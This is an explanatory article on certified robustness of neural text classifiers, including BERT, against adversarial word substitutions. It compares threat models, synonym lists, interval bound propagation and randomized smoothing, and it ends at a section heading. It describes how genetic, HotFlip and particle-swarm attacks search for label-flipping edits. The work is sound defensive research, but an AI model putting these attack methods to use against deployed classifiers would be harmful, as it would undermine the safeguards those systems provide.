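# How certified robustness in text classification depends on the attack model and the perturbation set

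## What a robustness certificate for a text classifier guarantees

A text classifier is a program that assigns a piece of text one label from a fixed list, such as positive or negative for a film review, spam or legitimate for an email, or a topic for a news story. Most current classifiers are neural networks, which do well on ordinary text but can change their label after an edit that a human reader would hardly notice. In *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) found a network that labelled a film review negative when it contained "finally found a movie worse than", but positive when "discovered" replaced "found".

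A robustness certificate is a proof that no edit of a stated kind can change a classifier's prediction on a given text. Certificates became attractive because defences tested only against known attacks kept failing against new ones. A certificate holds against any attack, known or new, that uses only the edits it covers, so its value depends on which edits those are.

### The permitted changes and the proof

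Let x be the original text and S(x) its perturbation set, which contains x and every altered text the attacker may submit in its place. The threat model determines S(x) by specifying what the attacker may change, how much, and with what knowledge of the classifier. Jia and colleagues use a synonym list, which gives the allowed replacements for each word, and let the attacker replace every word at once. The size of S(x) is then the product of the numbers of choices at each position. For the film reviews in their tests, the median size is 10^31 texts and the maximum is 10^271.

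Other threat models cap the number of changes. *CluCERT* (2025) caps the number of positions at which the words differ (the Hamming distance). *CERT-ED* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2024) also counts inserted and deleted words (the edit distance). All of these are stand-ins for sameness of meaning, and *AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) acknowledges that edit distance is only a syntactic one.

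A certification procedure takes a classifier f and a text x and returns yes or no. A yes must imply that f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ in S(x), a property called soundness. Practical procedures are rarely complete, so a no can mean either that some permitted text changes the label or that the proof was too loose to rule this out (Li, Xie and Li, 2020, *SoK*). Getting the exact answer in every case is NP-complete, so complete methods work only on small networks. Demonstrating a failure requires producing a permitted text that changes the label, which *When to Trust AI* (Kwiatkowska and Zhang, 2023) calls a witness.

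A robustness certificate guarantees only that the label stays constant, so a classifier that mislabels a review can hold a valid certificate for the wrong label. Accuracy figures therefore also require the original label to be correct. In deployment, the user has the text that arrived, which an attacker may already have altered, and wants to know whether the original would have received the same label. The proof must then work backwards, covering every original from which the attacker could have produced this text. Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026) note in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* that the edits to check can differ from the attacker's edits, so if the attacker can only insert words, the defender must check deletions.

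Two kinds of proof are common in work on text. Interval bound propagation passes a lower and an upper limit for every number through the network, which bounds the output over the whole perturbation set. Randomized smoothing classifies many random alterations of the text, takes the most frequent answer, and derives a certificate from the margin of the vote. The interval guarantee is unconditional, but the smoothing guarantee holds with a stated confidence because the procedure estimates the vote from a sample. *CERT-ED* uses 4,000 samples per text and a confidence of 95%. Zargarbashi and colleagues propose a weaker guarantee that requires much less computation. It limits the share of future inputs that the procedure approves even though an attacker has flipped their label. Because this limit applies to an average over inputs, it gives no assurance about any particular one.

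The proof covers every text in the perturbation set, so it does not matter how an attacker finds one. In *Text-CRS*, Zhang, Hong and colleagues (2023) therefore let the attacker use any method, with or without access to the model's internals, as long as the changes stay within the certified radius, which is the largest number of changes that provably leaves the prediction the same. With smoothing, the attacker may know every parameter of the network but not the random draws that the classifier will make on the submitted text.

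### A classifier small enough to check by hand

Take a classifier that adds up word weights and answers "positive" when the total is above zero. The input is "good film". "Good" has weight 1.0, and the synonym list lets the attacker replace it with "nice" (0.6) or "fine" (0.2). "Film" has weight 0.1 and may become "movie" (−0.1) or "picture" (−0.3). That makes nine texts, with these totals:

| | film (0.1) | movie (−0.1) | picture (−0.3) |
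|---|---|---|---|
| **good (1.0)** | 1.1 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| **nice (0.6)** | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| **fine (0.2)** | 0.3 | 0.1 | −0.1 |

Each word contributes independently, so the worst total is the sum of the lowest weight at each position, 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1. The classifier labels "fine picture" negative, so the input gets no certificate. Removing "picture" from the synonym list leaves six texts with a worst total of 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1, so the input is certified, even though the classifier and the input text haven't changed. Whether "picture" is a fair substitute for "film" is a question about English that verification cannot settle.

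Capping the number of changes works similarly. If the attacker can use the full list but make only one replacement, the worst they can do is "fine film" at 0.3, so the certified radius is one.

In the same example, a looser proof might ignore word positions and subtract the largest drop from any single replacement, 0.8 for changing "good" to "fine", once for each of the two permitted changes. The resulting bound is 1.1 − 1.6 = −0.5, so the proof fails to certify the prediction even with "picture" off the list, when all six remaining texts are positive. Withholding a certificate is always safe, but here it happens only because the proof is weak.

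Only one of the nine texts is harmful, and an attacker who tried two or three at random would probably miss it. A certificate must hold even for the worst text in the set, however rare that text is. The difference between random and worst-case changes is large in practice. In *Quantifying Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2022) attacked BERT, a widely used language model, on film reviews and succeeded in more than 89.7% of cases by changing 4.5 words on average. Yet in over 90% of the perturbation sets, random replacements left the label unchanged with probability above 0.9.

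### Three accuracies and their order

Many of the results come from four public datasets. IMDB contains film reviews, averaging about 230 words, which the classifier labels positive or negative. SST-2, drawn from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, has the same task but uses single sentences from film reviews. AG News contains news items, averaging 38 words, which the classifier sorts by topic. SNLI pairs a premise with a hypothesis, and the classifier decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. In the experiments of Jia and colleagues, the attacker may change only the hypothesis.

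Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs for which a classifier gives the correct label on every text in the input's perturbation set. Ideally, one would measure it directly, but 10^31 texts per review are too many to check. Yang and colleagues show that for any fixed cap on the number of changes, the number of texts grows only polynomially with length, which makes exhaustive checking possible in principle. But even three replacements in a 230-word review, with eight substitutes per word, give about a billion texts.

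Researchers therefore report two figures that bracket it. Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs for which they have a proof of correctness on the whole set. Every such input is robust, while some robust inputs lack a proof, so certified accuracy cannot exceed robust accuracy. Accuracy under attack is the share of inputs that the classifier still labels correctly after a particular search for a harmful text. Every robust input survives any search that stays inside the set, and some fragile inputs survive because the search missed the harmful text. Hence:

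certified accuracy ≤ robust accuracy ≤ accuracy under attack

The right-hand inequality fails if the attack leaves the set, and with smoothing the left-hand one holds only up to the stated confidence.

Robust accuracy lies between certified accuracy and accuracy under attack, so a smaller gap between the two gives a more precise estimate. Jia and colleagues tested convolutional networks on 1,000 IMDB reviews using a genetic attack, which mutates and recombines candidate texts. A network they had trained to be certifiable scored 74.2% certified and 75.0% under attack, so its robust accuracy is known to within a point. The same architecture trained on extra, randomly altered copies of the reviews scored 0.3% and 35.2%, so its robust accuracy could be anywhere between those figures.

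For short texts with few permitted changes, exhaustive search can determine whether any of those changes alters the classification. Huang, Stanforth and colleagues (2019), in *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation*, allowed up to three keyboard typos per sentence on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank and classified every variant, as many as 1,436,026 for one sentence. They compared this search with the HotFlip attack. In their table, adversarial training means training on texts that the attack found.

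| Training method | Unaltered text (%) | Under attack (%) | Exact robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 79.8 | 36.5 | 10.3 |
| Random alterations added | 79.8 | 37.8 | 13.7 |
| Adversarial | 79.0 | 74.9 | 25.8 |
| Certifiable (interval bounds) | 74.2 | 73.1 | 73.1 |

Adversarial training ranks first when judged by the HotFlip attack alone, but its exact robust accuracy is 49 points lower. In one case that HotFlip missed, replacing "seen" with "sern" in the sentence "you've seen them a million times" changed the label from negative to positive. The sentence has only 2,951 permitted variants, so the failure was not hard to find. HotFlip missed it because the network had learned to resist the texts that HotFlip tends to produce.

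### Two meanings of "attack model"

Researchers use "attack model" in two senses. In *Improving the robustness and accuracy of biomedical language models through adversarial training* (2021), it means the whole system that produces a harmful text, with one module to generate candidates and another to search among them. Jia and colleagues use it to mean only the permitted changes. A certificate applies only to the permitted changes but holds regardless of how an attacker searches among them, so a reader who confuses the two senses will misjudge what it covers. Calling the search the "attack" and the permitted changes the "threat model" avoids this confusion.

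The software library *TextAttack* (2020) makes the division explicit. It builds every attack from a goal (such as any wrong label), a transformation that generates changes, constraints that rule out some of them, and a search method. The transformation and constraints together determine the perturbation set, so replacing a greedy search with a genetic one does not change it.

In *Searching for a Search Method*, Yoo, Morris and colleagues (2020) varied the search procedure and the perturbation set separately. They ran ten search procedures against BERT on Yelp reviews. When substitutes had to be close neighbours in a space of word vectors, the attack success rate ranged from 29.9% to 47.2% depending on the procedure. When substitutes came from HowNet, a database of units of meaning, it ranged from 72.3% to 96.6%. The weakest search in the looser HowNet set beat the strongest search in the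 stricter word-vector set by 25 percentage points. A success rate is almost impossible to interpret without its perturbation set, and Yoo, Morris and colleagues complain that new attacks often introduce a new search and a new set at once.

Sometimes the perturbation set is not well defined. An earlier version of the genetic attack recomputed the permitted substitutes after every change, so one replacement could allow or forbid others, and the same word could be replaced several times. Jia and colleagues had to define the permitted substitutes relative to the original text, with at most one replacement per position, before they could state what a certificate would cover.

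### How the set changes the figure

For a fixed classifier, enlarging the perturbation set cannot raise robust accuracy. Suppose a second set T(x) contains S(x) for every test input x. A classifier that is correct on every text in T(x) is also correct on every text in S(x), so every input that is robust for T is also robust for S. A certificate for a large set therefore covers any smaller set inside it, and a text in the small set that the classifier gets wrong also disproves robustness for the large one.

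The argument can't be used to predict how far the figure will fall, or to compare sets when neither contains the other, such as unlimited synonym replacement and three arbitrary edits. It also concerns robust accuracy, whereas published figures are usually certified accuracies, which the set affects in less obvious ways.

A larger perturbation set can make the proof looser. In *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond* (2020), three proof methods certify the same normally trained Transformer, a common type of language network, against the replacement of a single word. Their certified accuracies are 65.0%, 60.6% and 0.6%. The model's actual robust accuracy is the same in all three cases and must be at least 65.0%, so the 0.6% result is due to a loose proof. With six replaced words, the results are 38.7%, 35.0% and 0.6%. The last method, plain interval bounds,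 gives the same result because it allows for the replacement of every word at once, regardless of the limit on replacements. These results don't show how much of the drop from 65.0% to 38.7% is lost robustness and how much is added looseness.

The perturbation set also shapes the classifier. Certifiable training minimises a bound on the worst error over a chosen set, so a different set produces a different network, and the monotonicity argument no longer applies. When training targeted one replaced word, the same type of Transformer reached 77.3% certified accuracy at that budget, up from 65.0%, while its accuracy on unaltered text fell from 82.0% to 78.5%. The effect can be large with smoothing, because the random alterations have to match the threat model. *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (2026) reports that, at a text corruption rate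 of 0.25, a smoothed classifier for combined text and image inputs had an accuracy of 32.4% when the corruption could affect any part of the prompt and 94.9% when it could affect only an appended suffix. Both figures are accuracies before certification, so most of the accuracy under the wider threat model was already lost before any certificate was computed.

The choice of perturbation set can change which method ranks first. In the typo experiment, certifiable training had the lowest accuracy on unaltered text, 74.2%, which is its robust accuracy when the set contains only the original. With three typos allowed, it led adversarial training by 47 points. Huang, Stanforth and colleagues repeated the comparison with up to three synonym replacements, which give at most 5,136 variants per sentence, and the lead shrank to 1.9 points (76.5% against 74.6%). From the synonym result alone, a reader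 could reasonably prefer adversarial training, which kept more accuracy on unaltered text. Changing the kind of edit can matter even more. Huang, Marchant and colleagues point out that a certificate covering only substitutions no longer applies once a single word is inserted.

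## Synonym lists and certificates from interval bounds

Jia and colleagues trained the first neural networks with a proof of robustness to every combination of synonym replacements in a text. The proof assumes a fixed synonym list that doesn't change while the attacker searches, so much of the preparation went into the list.

### Making the list

A word vector is a row of numbers representing a word, and training usually places words that occur in similar contexts close together. Opposites also occur in similar contexts ("a good film", "a bad film"), so close neighbours in ordinary vectors are often poor substitutes. Jia and colleagues instead looked for neighbours in counter-fitted vectors, which are adjusted after training so that antonyms lie far apart. A word's neighbours are the eight nearest words in that space, excluding any beyond a distance threshold. The classifier uses a different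 set of vectors, GloVe, so the counter-fitted ones only determine which words the attacker may substitute.

Some neighbours make no sense in a particular sentence, and a language model screens these out. It scores the passage from six words before the replacement to six words after it. A substitute w′ stays on the list for that position if

log P(passage with w′) ≥ log P(original passage) − 5.

If the logarithms are natural, the filter is lenient, because it accepts even a substitute that makes the passage almost 150 times less probable. Replacements in the tests include "wicked" for "bad" and "period" for "times", and whether human readers accept such swaps is a separate question.

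Jia and colleagues train the network without the filter, so it has to withstand every neighbour, whether or not it fits the context. They did not want the network to become specialised to one language model. The certified accuracies they report, however, refer to the smaller, filtered set.

For a review of 230 words, the median of 10^31 texts per film review amounts to a geometric mean of about 1.4 choices per position, counting the original word. The same number would result if 32 or 33 positions had eight substitutes each and every other word were fixed, so the median doesn't imply that nearly every word can change.

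### Why the original attack had no fixed set

The list is derived from an attack in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* by Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues (2018). Their algorithm picks a word at random and finds its eight nearest neighbours among counter-fitted word vectors, within a distance of 0.5. It keeps the four that a language model ranks highest in the current sentence, then inserts the one that most raises the probability of the wrong label. It does this to a population of altered texts and recombines the more successful ones. The attack can change at most 20% of the words on IMDB and 25% on SNLI. It fooled the classifier on 97% of the IMDB reviews, changing 14.7% of the words on average, and on 70% of the SNLI sentence pairs, changing 23%.

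The attacker's options change at every step. Once "film" has become "picture", the candidates for that position are the neighbours of "picture". The texts the attacker can reach therefore depend on the order of the changes, on how long the search runs, and on the classifier, since each step inserts the most damaging candidate. One could define the perturbation set as every text the algorithm might produce, but listing those texts would mean following every possible path, and the set would differ from one classifier to another.

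Each word's options are fixed in advance, so the set is a product of independent choices, which the interval method relies on. Jia and colleagues also used a fixed probability threshold, where Alzantot and colleagues had kept the top four candidates, and dropped the cap on changed words. Neither set contains the other, because the new one includes texts with every replaceable word changed, which the original cap ruled out, but excludes texts in which one word has been replaced several times in succession.

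A calculation that Jia and colleagues made for another purpose shows how far such drift could go. They considered whether a network could be made robust with little effort by giving neighbouring words the same vector, so that no replacement would affect its output. But giving every pair of neighbours the same vector also merges words connected only through a chain of neighbours. This put 19,122 of the 50,000 words in the vocabulary into a single class, which contained "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible". A sentiment classifier that cannot tell these apart is useless. To be robust and still useful, the network has to give the same answer within each word's own neighbourhood while separating the two ends of a chain.

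Of the remaining 30,878 words, 24,389 have no neighbours, so an attacker cannot change them. A network can therefore score well in training by basing its decisions on these words, without becoming robust in any useful sense. Jia and colleagues saw this danger for words outside the counter-fitted vocabulary and deleted them from the IMDB reviews before classification. But the network can still rely on words inside the vocabulary that have no neighbours, which make up almost half of it.

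Eight-neighbour lists also need not be symmetric. "Nice" may be among the eight nearest words to "good" without "good" being among the eight nearest to "nice". This does no harm in the benchmark, because the proof starts from the unaltered review. In deployment the proof has to start from the submitted text, and the set built around that text may not contain the original.

### From a list to a box

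Interval bound propagation needs a range for every number that enters the network. Write φ(w) for the vector of word w. At position i, the range for coordinate j runs from the smallest to the largest value among the permitted words:

ℓ_ij = min φ(w)_j and u_ij = max φ(w)_j, over all words w permitted at position i.

Together these ranges form the smallest axis-aligned box that contains the vectors of all the permitted words. The box also contains infinitely many points that are not word vectors, and the proof has to hold for those too.

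An invented example with two coordinates, a and b, shows a drawback of interval bounds. Suppose the attacker may replace "good" with "nice", "fine" or "solid", and the classifier predicts "positive" when a − b + 1.5 is above zero.

| Word | a | b | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| good | 1 | 1 | 1.5 |
| nice | 2 | 1 | 2.5 |
| fine | 1 | 2 | 0.5 |
| solid | 4 | 4 | 1.5 |

All four words score above zero, so the classifier is robust. Without "solid", the box runs from 1 to 2 in both directions. Its lowest score is 1 − 2 + 1.5 = 0.5, at the corner where "fine" lies, so the proof succeeds. Adding "solid" extends the box to run from 1 to 4 in both directions. The lowest score is then 1 − 4 + 1.5 = −1.5, at the corner (1, 4). The proof fails even though no word lies at that corner and "solid" scores the same as "good".

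One remedy is to draw the box later, after the network has computed a − b + 1.5 for each word separately. The four results then run from 0.5 to 2.5, and the proof succeeds again. This is possible only until the network combines information from different words, because after that point every combination of words has its own result. Jia and colleagues put one trainable layer before that point, and interval training adjusted it so that a box fits the words tightly. With this layer, a convolutional network (which reads short windows of neighbouring words) reached 72.5% certified accuracy on their development reviews. They could not train it beyond 52.2% with the box around the original GloVe vectors or with no extra layer.

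### Through the network to a decision

From here on, each step computes the range of an output from the ranges of its inputs.

The range of a weighted sum is easiest to compute from midpoints and half-widths. The midpoint of the output is the weighted sum of the input midpoints plus the constant. Its half-width is the sum of the input half-widths, each multiplied by the absolute value of its weight. In the example with "solid", both input midpoints are 2.5 and both half-widths are 1.5. The output has midpoint 1.5 and half-width 3, so it ranges from −1.5 to 4.5. The usual activation functions never decrease as their input grows, so evaluating them at the two ends of a range gives the new ends.

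Earlier work had already computed interval bounds for image networks. Language networks also multiply one computed value by another, for instance in the gates of an LSTM, a network that reads a text word by word and updates a memory as it goes. The smallest and largest products occur at the ends of the two ranges, so it is enough to multiply the four pairs of endpoints. For example, ranges from −1 to 2 and from 3 to 4 give products of −3, −4, 6 and 8, so the product ranges from −4 to 8.

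Attention, which weighs the words of a text against each other, needs the softmax function as well. Softmax turns a list of scores into positive shares that add up to one. The share of word c is largest when its own score is as high as possible and all the others are as low as possible:

upper limit = exp(u_c) / (exp(u_c) + Σ exp(ℓ_j)), summed over all j other than c.

Swapping the upper and lower limits gives the lower limit of the share. If one word's score is between 1 and 2 and another's is between 0 and 1, the upper limits of their shares are 0.88 and 0.5. These limits add up to more than one, which the actual shares can't do.

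That excess is typical of the method. Each rule is exact for a single operation on independent inputs, but ranges don't record how one number depends on another. For example, if a gate g lies between 0.2 and 0.8, then g(1 − g) lies between 0.16 and 0.25, but interval arithmetic gives 0.04 to 0.64 because it treats g and 1 − g as independent. The excess can grow from step to step in a long computation.

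The final step gives a range for each label's score. The proof succeeds if the correct label's lower limit is above the upper limit of every other label. With two labels and a single score, as in the film reviews, the whole range has to lie on the correct side of zero. Certifying 1,000 reviews this way took five seconds, while the genetic attack on the same reviews took over three hours.

### Training on the worst case

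Interval bounds are nearly useless on a network that nobody trained with them in mind. Jia and colleagues therefore made the bound part of the training objective. The final ranges give an upper limit on the loss, the number that measures how wrong the network is, over the whole box. Training minimises

(1 − κ) × loss on the original text + κ × upper limit of the loss,

where κ sets the weight of the worst case. They raised it to 0.8 for IMDB and 0.5 for SNLI. The objective pushes the network towards correct answers on altered texts and, at the same time, towards weights for which the interval bounds are tight. A network can satisfy the second demand by giving up distinctions that would have helped on ordinary text.

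An untrained network has difficulty learning from the full boxes, so the boxes start as single points at the original words and grow to full size over the first part of training. Starting at full size lowered the convolutional network's certified accuracy by about five percentage points. One pass through the training data took two to four times as long as in ordinary training.

### The results of 2019

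Each table cell gives certified accuracy followed by accuracy under the genetic attack, both in per cent. The IMDB figures come from 1,000 reviews and the SNLI figures from all 9,824 test pairs. The bag-of-words networks ignore word order and average or add up the word vectors.

| Data and network | Normal training | Random alterations added | Interval training |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, bag of words | 0.8 / 9.6 | 3.5 / 34.6 | 68.9 / 70.5 |
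| IMDB, convolutional | 0.1 / 7.9 | 0.3 / 35.2 | 74.2 / 75.0 |
| IMDB, LSTM | 0.0 / 6.9 | 0.0 / 33.0 | 63.0 / 64.7 |
| SNLI, bag of words | 2.3 / 40.5 | 7.7 / 68.5 | 72.7 / 75.0 |
| SNLI, attention | 1.4 / 40.3 | 1.4 / 70.8 | 72.4 / 73.7 |

On IMDB, the convolutional network's accuracy under attack was more than twice as high with interval training as with training on random alterations. The advantage was only three to six points on SNLI, where the attacker can change only the hypothesis. Hypotheses average nine words, so a few random alterations cover much more of the perturbation set than they do for a long review. The short hypotheses also suggest that the attack misses fewer alterations that would cause errors. If so, loose bounds mostly explain why the attention network trained on random alterations had a certified accuracy of only 1.4% but answered 70.8% correctly under attack.

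The guarantee came with lower accuracy on ordinary text. The convolutional network fell from 89% to 81% on unaltered reviews, and the bag-of-words network fell from 83% to 79% on SNLI. The drop on reviews does not look like overfitting, because the network scored only 86% on its training reviews. Making it deeper or wider did not help. Jia and colleagues suspected that better optimisation or tighter bounds might help, and some of the later work followed up on tighter bounds.

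The remaining errors were also different. Of the successful attacks on the normally trained network, 92% changed an answer that the network had given with more than 70% confidence. For the interval-trained network, the figure was 14%. The attack either flipped the interval-trained network's answer with a couple of changes or failed, whereas it needed 15 changes in one case against the normally trained network.

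### Tighter boxes for the same list

Later interval methods could raise certified accuracy without changing the synonym list, because the list is built from counter-fitted vectors while the box is computed from the classifier's own word vectors. In *Robustness-Aware Word Embedding Improves Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2023) trained the classifier's vectors so that each word's substitutes lie close to it. Doing only that would also pull unrelated words together through the chains described above, so their training objective also pushes each word away from randomly chosen non-synonyms until they are a set distance apart.

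Combining the new vectors with interval training raised certified accuracy from 76.73% to 84.78% on IMDB and from 69.15% to 76.95% on SST-2. With the new vectors and just one epoch of ordinary training, a network reached 72.37% on IMDB, close to what Jia and colleagues had achieved with full interval training. More ordinary training lowered certified accuracy, presumably because it does not keep the bounds tight.

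The size of the gain depends on the baseline. For interval training without the new vectors, Wang and colleagues list 67.83% with the original small network and 76.73% with their own larger and better-tuned one, while Jia and colleagues had reported 74.2%. The spread between these baselines is about as large as the improvement. The 76.73% baseline gives the fairest comparison because it uses the same architecture. That baseline scored 74.9% under the genetic attack, which is below its certified accuracy. This would be impossible on the same inputs, but the attack was run on a random sample of 1,000 texts, so sampling error could explain the difference.

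Wang and colleagues also trained networks on a random part of each word's substitutes and then certified them against the full list. As the share seen in training shrank, certified accuracy dropped quickly with plain interval training but fell much less with ordinary training on the new vectors. The proof still requires the complete list, so the experiment does not measure robustness to words missing from it.

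Using the same synonym list across papers is difficult because their descriptions of it differ. Wang and colleagues say they use the list of Jia and colleagues, but they give its threshold as a cosine similarity of at least 0.8, whereas Alzantot and colleagues gave a Euclidean distance of 0.5. For vectors of length one, squared distance equals 2 − 2 × cosine, so a distance of 0.5 corresponds to a cosine of 0.875, which is stricter. TextAttack's ready-made version of the attack that Jia and colleagues used limits the squared distance to 0.5, which corresponds to a cosine of 0.75. It also limits changes to 20% of the words, while the certificates have no such limit. This version therefore allows fewer changed words than the certificates cover but possibly more synonyms for each word, so the accuracy measured under it is not necessarily an upper bound on robust accuracy.

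### Bounds on slopes, and a looser use of "certified"

Two more recent methods bound how steeply the output can change and not which values it can take. Bouri and Saoud (2025), in *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP*, compute a number M_ij that is at least as large as the slope of output i with respect to input coordinate j anywhere in the input space. If a replacement shifts each coordinate by δ_j, output i can change by at most

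Σ_j M_ij |δ_j|.

When the possible change in the scores is too small to close the gap between the correct label and the next one, the answer cannot change. Training adds the sum of all M_ij to the loss. This is faster than interval training. For a bidirectional LSTM, one pass through the IMDB training data took 25 seconds, compared with almost five minutes for interval training.

Both methods start from the usual substitution sets, with eight neighbours within a distance of 0.5, but the sets are described as neighbours in GloVe space, with no mention of counter-fitting. Ordinary GloVe vectors do not keep antonyms apart, so sets built from them may include antonyms.

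The bigger problem is that the headline figures are not certified. Bouri and Saoud report 84.3% "certified robust accuracy" on IMDB, but their results table shows that this is the accuracy under one attack, a particle swarm search. That search takes its substitutes from HowNet, so it does not stay inside the stated perturbation set. The figure is therefore not an upper bound on robust accuracy over that set, and without a proof it is not a lower bound either.

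Bouri, Erradi and Saoud (2026), in *S-GBT*, add a limit T_ijk on the second derivatives, which measure how fast the slopes themselves change. Their bound on the change in output i is

Σ_j M_ij |δ_j| + ½ Σ_jk T_ijk |δ_j| |δ_k|.

M already limits the slope everywhere, so the first term is a valid bound by itself. The second-order term is never negative, so adding it can only loosen that bound. It would help if the first term used the actual slope at the original text. The method is presented as giving tighter certificates, but any benefit must therefore come from its effect on training.

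That benefit is hard to confirm from the reported numbers. The 90.7% that Bouri and colleagues call certified on Yahoo! Answers, a dataset of questions in ten topics, is again accuracy under the particle swarm attack, measured only on texts that the network had already classified correctly. The network's accuracy on unaltered text was 63.3%, so it classified about 57% of all inputs correctly under attack. They compare the 90.7% with 67.3% for the earlier method. The 67.3% also appears in the earlier paper, which used a plain random sample of 1,000 test texts. If it is a share of all inputs, the new network is about ten points worse under this attack, not 23.4 points better.

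### Transformers

No Transformer of the size now in common use has so far been certified with plain interval bounds. Attention multiplies ranges by ranges and passes the results through softmax, and BERT does this in twelve successive layers. Wang and colleagues say this is why their method does not extend to BERT. The tighter Transformer bounds in *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond* and the interval bounds of Huang and colleagues for typos and synonyms apply only to a limited number of replaced words. Neither covers the unlimited replacement that Jia and colleagues certified.

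The CISS method keeps the unlimited synonym set and uses intervals for only part of the proof. The classifier adds random noise to the internal representation of a text, and the vote margin determines how far that representation can shift without changing the answer. Interval bounds give an upper limit on the shift that synonym replacement can cause. When those bounds are loose, the classifier has to tolerate a larger shift than the synonyms can produce.

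Ye, Yin and colleagues, in *UniT*, removed the intervals from this scheme by adding the noise directly to the word vectors that enter BERT. There the largest possible shift is easy to compute exactly. If d_i is the distance from the word at position i to its farthest permitted substitute, the largest shift for the whole text is

√(d_1² + d_2² + … + d_n²),

because the attacker can choose each word independently. No range has to pass through the network, so the depth of BERT no longer matters for this step. As in CISS, though, the guarantee rests on a sampled vote.

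## Synonym lists and certificates from random substitution

Randomized smoothing needs only a network's outputs, so it works on networks too deep for interval bounds. *SAFER* (Ye, Gong and Liu, 2020) applies it to synonym replacement and obtains certificates for BERT against an attacker who may replace every word at once. Its proof depends on how much the random replacements for a word resemble those for its synonyms, whereas the interval method depends on where synonyms lie in the classifier's vector space.

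### The attacker's words and the classifier's words

SAFER classifies a text by majority vote over thousands of versions, each with every word replaced at random. It therefore attaches two sets of words to each word x in the vocabulary.

The synonym set S_x holds the words that the attacker may substitute for x. Ye and colleagues include every word whose vector has a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with the vector of x. They start with GloVe vectors, apply counter-fitting, and then remove what all the vectors have in common. This rule is symmetric, unlike a list of eight nearest neighbours, so a certificate for a submitted text also covers the original text that an attacker changed to produce it.

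The classifier draws its random replacements for a word x from the noise set P_x. (Ye and colleagues call this the "perturbation set", although the attacker doesn't use it.) To build P_x, they start from x and follow chains of synonyms until they have collected every connected word. P_x is the K words in this group most similar to x, or the whole group if it has fewer than K words. The default is K = 100.

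The noise sets are larger than the synonym sets so that neighbouring words have more similar noise sets. Once an attacker has changed "good" to "nice", the classifier draws from the noise set of "nice", and the vote stays stable only if that set is nearly the same as the one for "good". Two neighbouring words may share few of their close synonyms but most of their 100 nearest words. In a group of fewer than K words, all the words have the same noise set, so exchanging one for another does not affect the vote.

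### How far a replacement can move the vote

Let q_x be the smallest share of its noise set that x has in common with any of its synonyms:

q_x = min |P_x ∩ P_x′| / |P_x|, over all x′ in S_x.

For a whole text X, define

q_X = 1 − (product of q_x over all words in X).

If the attacker may change at most R words, the product includes only the R words with the lowest overlap. A high q_x is good for the defender, but a high q_X is bad.

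By the theorem, no permitted change to X can raise or lower any label's share of the vote by more than q_X. To see why, suppose the noise set of "good" is {good, nice, fine, great} and that of "nice" is {nice, good, fine, pleasant}, so the overlap is 3/4. A text with two such words has 16 equally likely random versions. After the attacker replaces both words, there are again 16, and 3 × 3 = 9 of them are the same as before. The network gives the same answers on those nine. In the worst case, it gave the correct label to all seven versions that disappeared and gives the rival label to all seven new ones. The correct label's share then falls by 7/16, which is q_X, and the rival's rises by the same amount.

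The correct label can lose q_X while the strongest rival gains q_X, so a certificate requires

(share of the correct label) − (share of the strongest rival) > 2 q_X.

Ye and colleagues also prove that this bound is the tightest possible given only the network's vote shares, because for any given shares, some network would lose the full amount. The network under test may be far more stable than this worst case, but SAFER cannot take that into account. If "plot" and "terrible" have the same overlap, SAFER subtracts the same amount from the margin for replacing either one, even if "plot" has no effect on the network's output.

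### Forty replaceable words

With noise sets of 100 words, an overlap of 0.99 means that the two sets differ by one word. If 40 words in a review have this overlap and the rest have an overlap of 1, the product is 0.99^40 ≈ 0.67, so q_X ≈ 0.33 and the margin must exceed 0.66. With two labels, the correct one then needs more than 83% of the vote.

Now give each of the 40 words one more synonym, slightly further away, whose noise set shares only 98 words. The product falls to 0.98^40 ≈ 0.45, q_X rises to 0.55, and the required margin is 1.11. A margin cannot exceed 1, so even a unanimous vote earns no certificate. The noise sets are the same as before, so the classifier still gives the same answer to every text. A slightly wider list can therefore remove every certificate from a set of such reviews without any change in the classifier. (In SAFER the noise sets are derived from the synonym links,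 so a wider list may also change the classifier if it connects new words to a group.)

Ye and colleagues estimate the vote by classifying 5,000 random versions of each text, and they allow a 1% chance of error. With two labels, this sampling adds 0.046 to the margin that the observed vote must exceed. A text can then contain at most 64 words with an overlap of 0.99 and still be certifiable.

With noise sets of 100 words, an overlap is either 1 or at most 0.99, so every certified review has at most 64 words with an overlap below 1. Ye and colleagues certified about four fifths of their IMDB reviews at this setting. Reviews average about 230 words, so most words in a typical review must have an overlap of exactly 1. These words either have no synonyms or belong to a small group.

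### The size of the noise set

Ye and colleagues varied K for a convolutional network on IMDB while keeping the attacker's synonym list fixed. The last column, which follows from the theorem and the sampling rule, gives the largest number of words that can have an overlap below 1 while a unanimous vote still yields a certificate.

| K | Unaltered text (%) | Certified (%) | Most words with overlap below 1 |
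|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 88.47 | 65.58 | 12 |
| 50 | 88.48 | 77.32 | 32 |
| 100 | 88.09 | 81.16 | 64 |
| 250 | 84.83 | 79.98 | 161 |
| 1,000 | 67.54 | 65.13 | 647 |

At K = 20 the classifier is accurate, but a single unshared word reduces the overlap by 5%, so many correct answers can't be certified. At K = 1,000 almost every correct answer is certified, but far fewer answers are correct. Noise sets of that size include unrelated words linked by chains of synonyms. Certified accuracy varies by 16 points in this table even though the attacker's options stay the same.

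The best size varies. When Zhang and colleagues reran SAFER with BERT on 500 IMDB reviews as a baseline for Text-CRS, it certified 86.4% at size 50, 82.8% at 100 and 75.8% at 250.

### Results against the interval method

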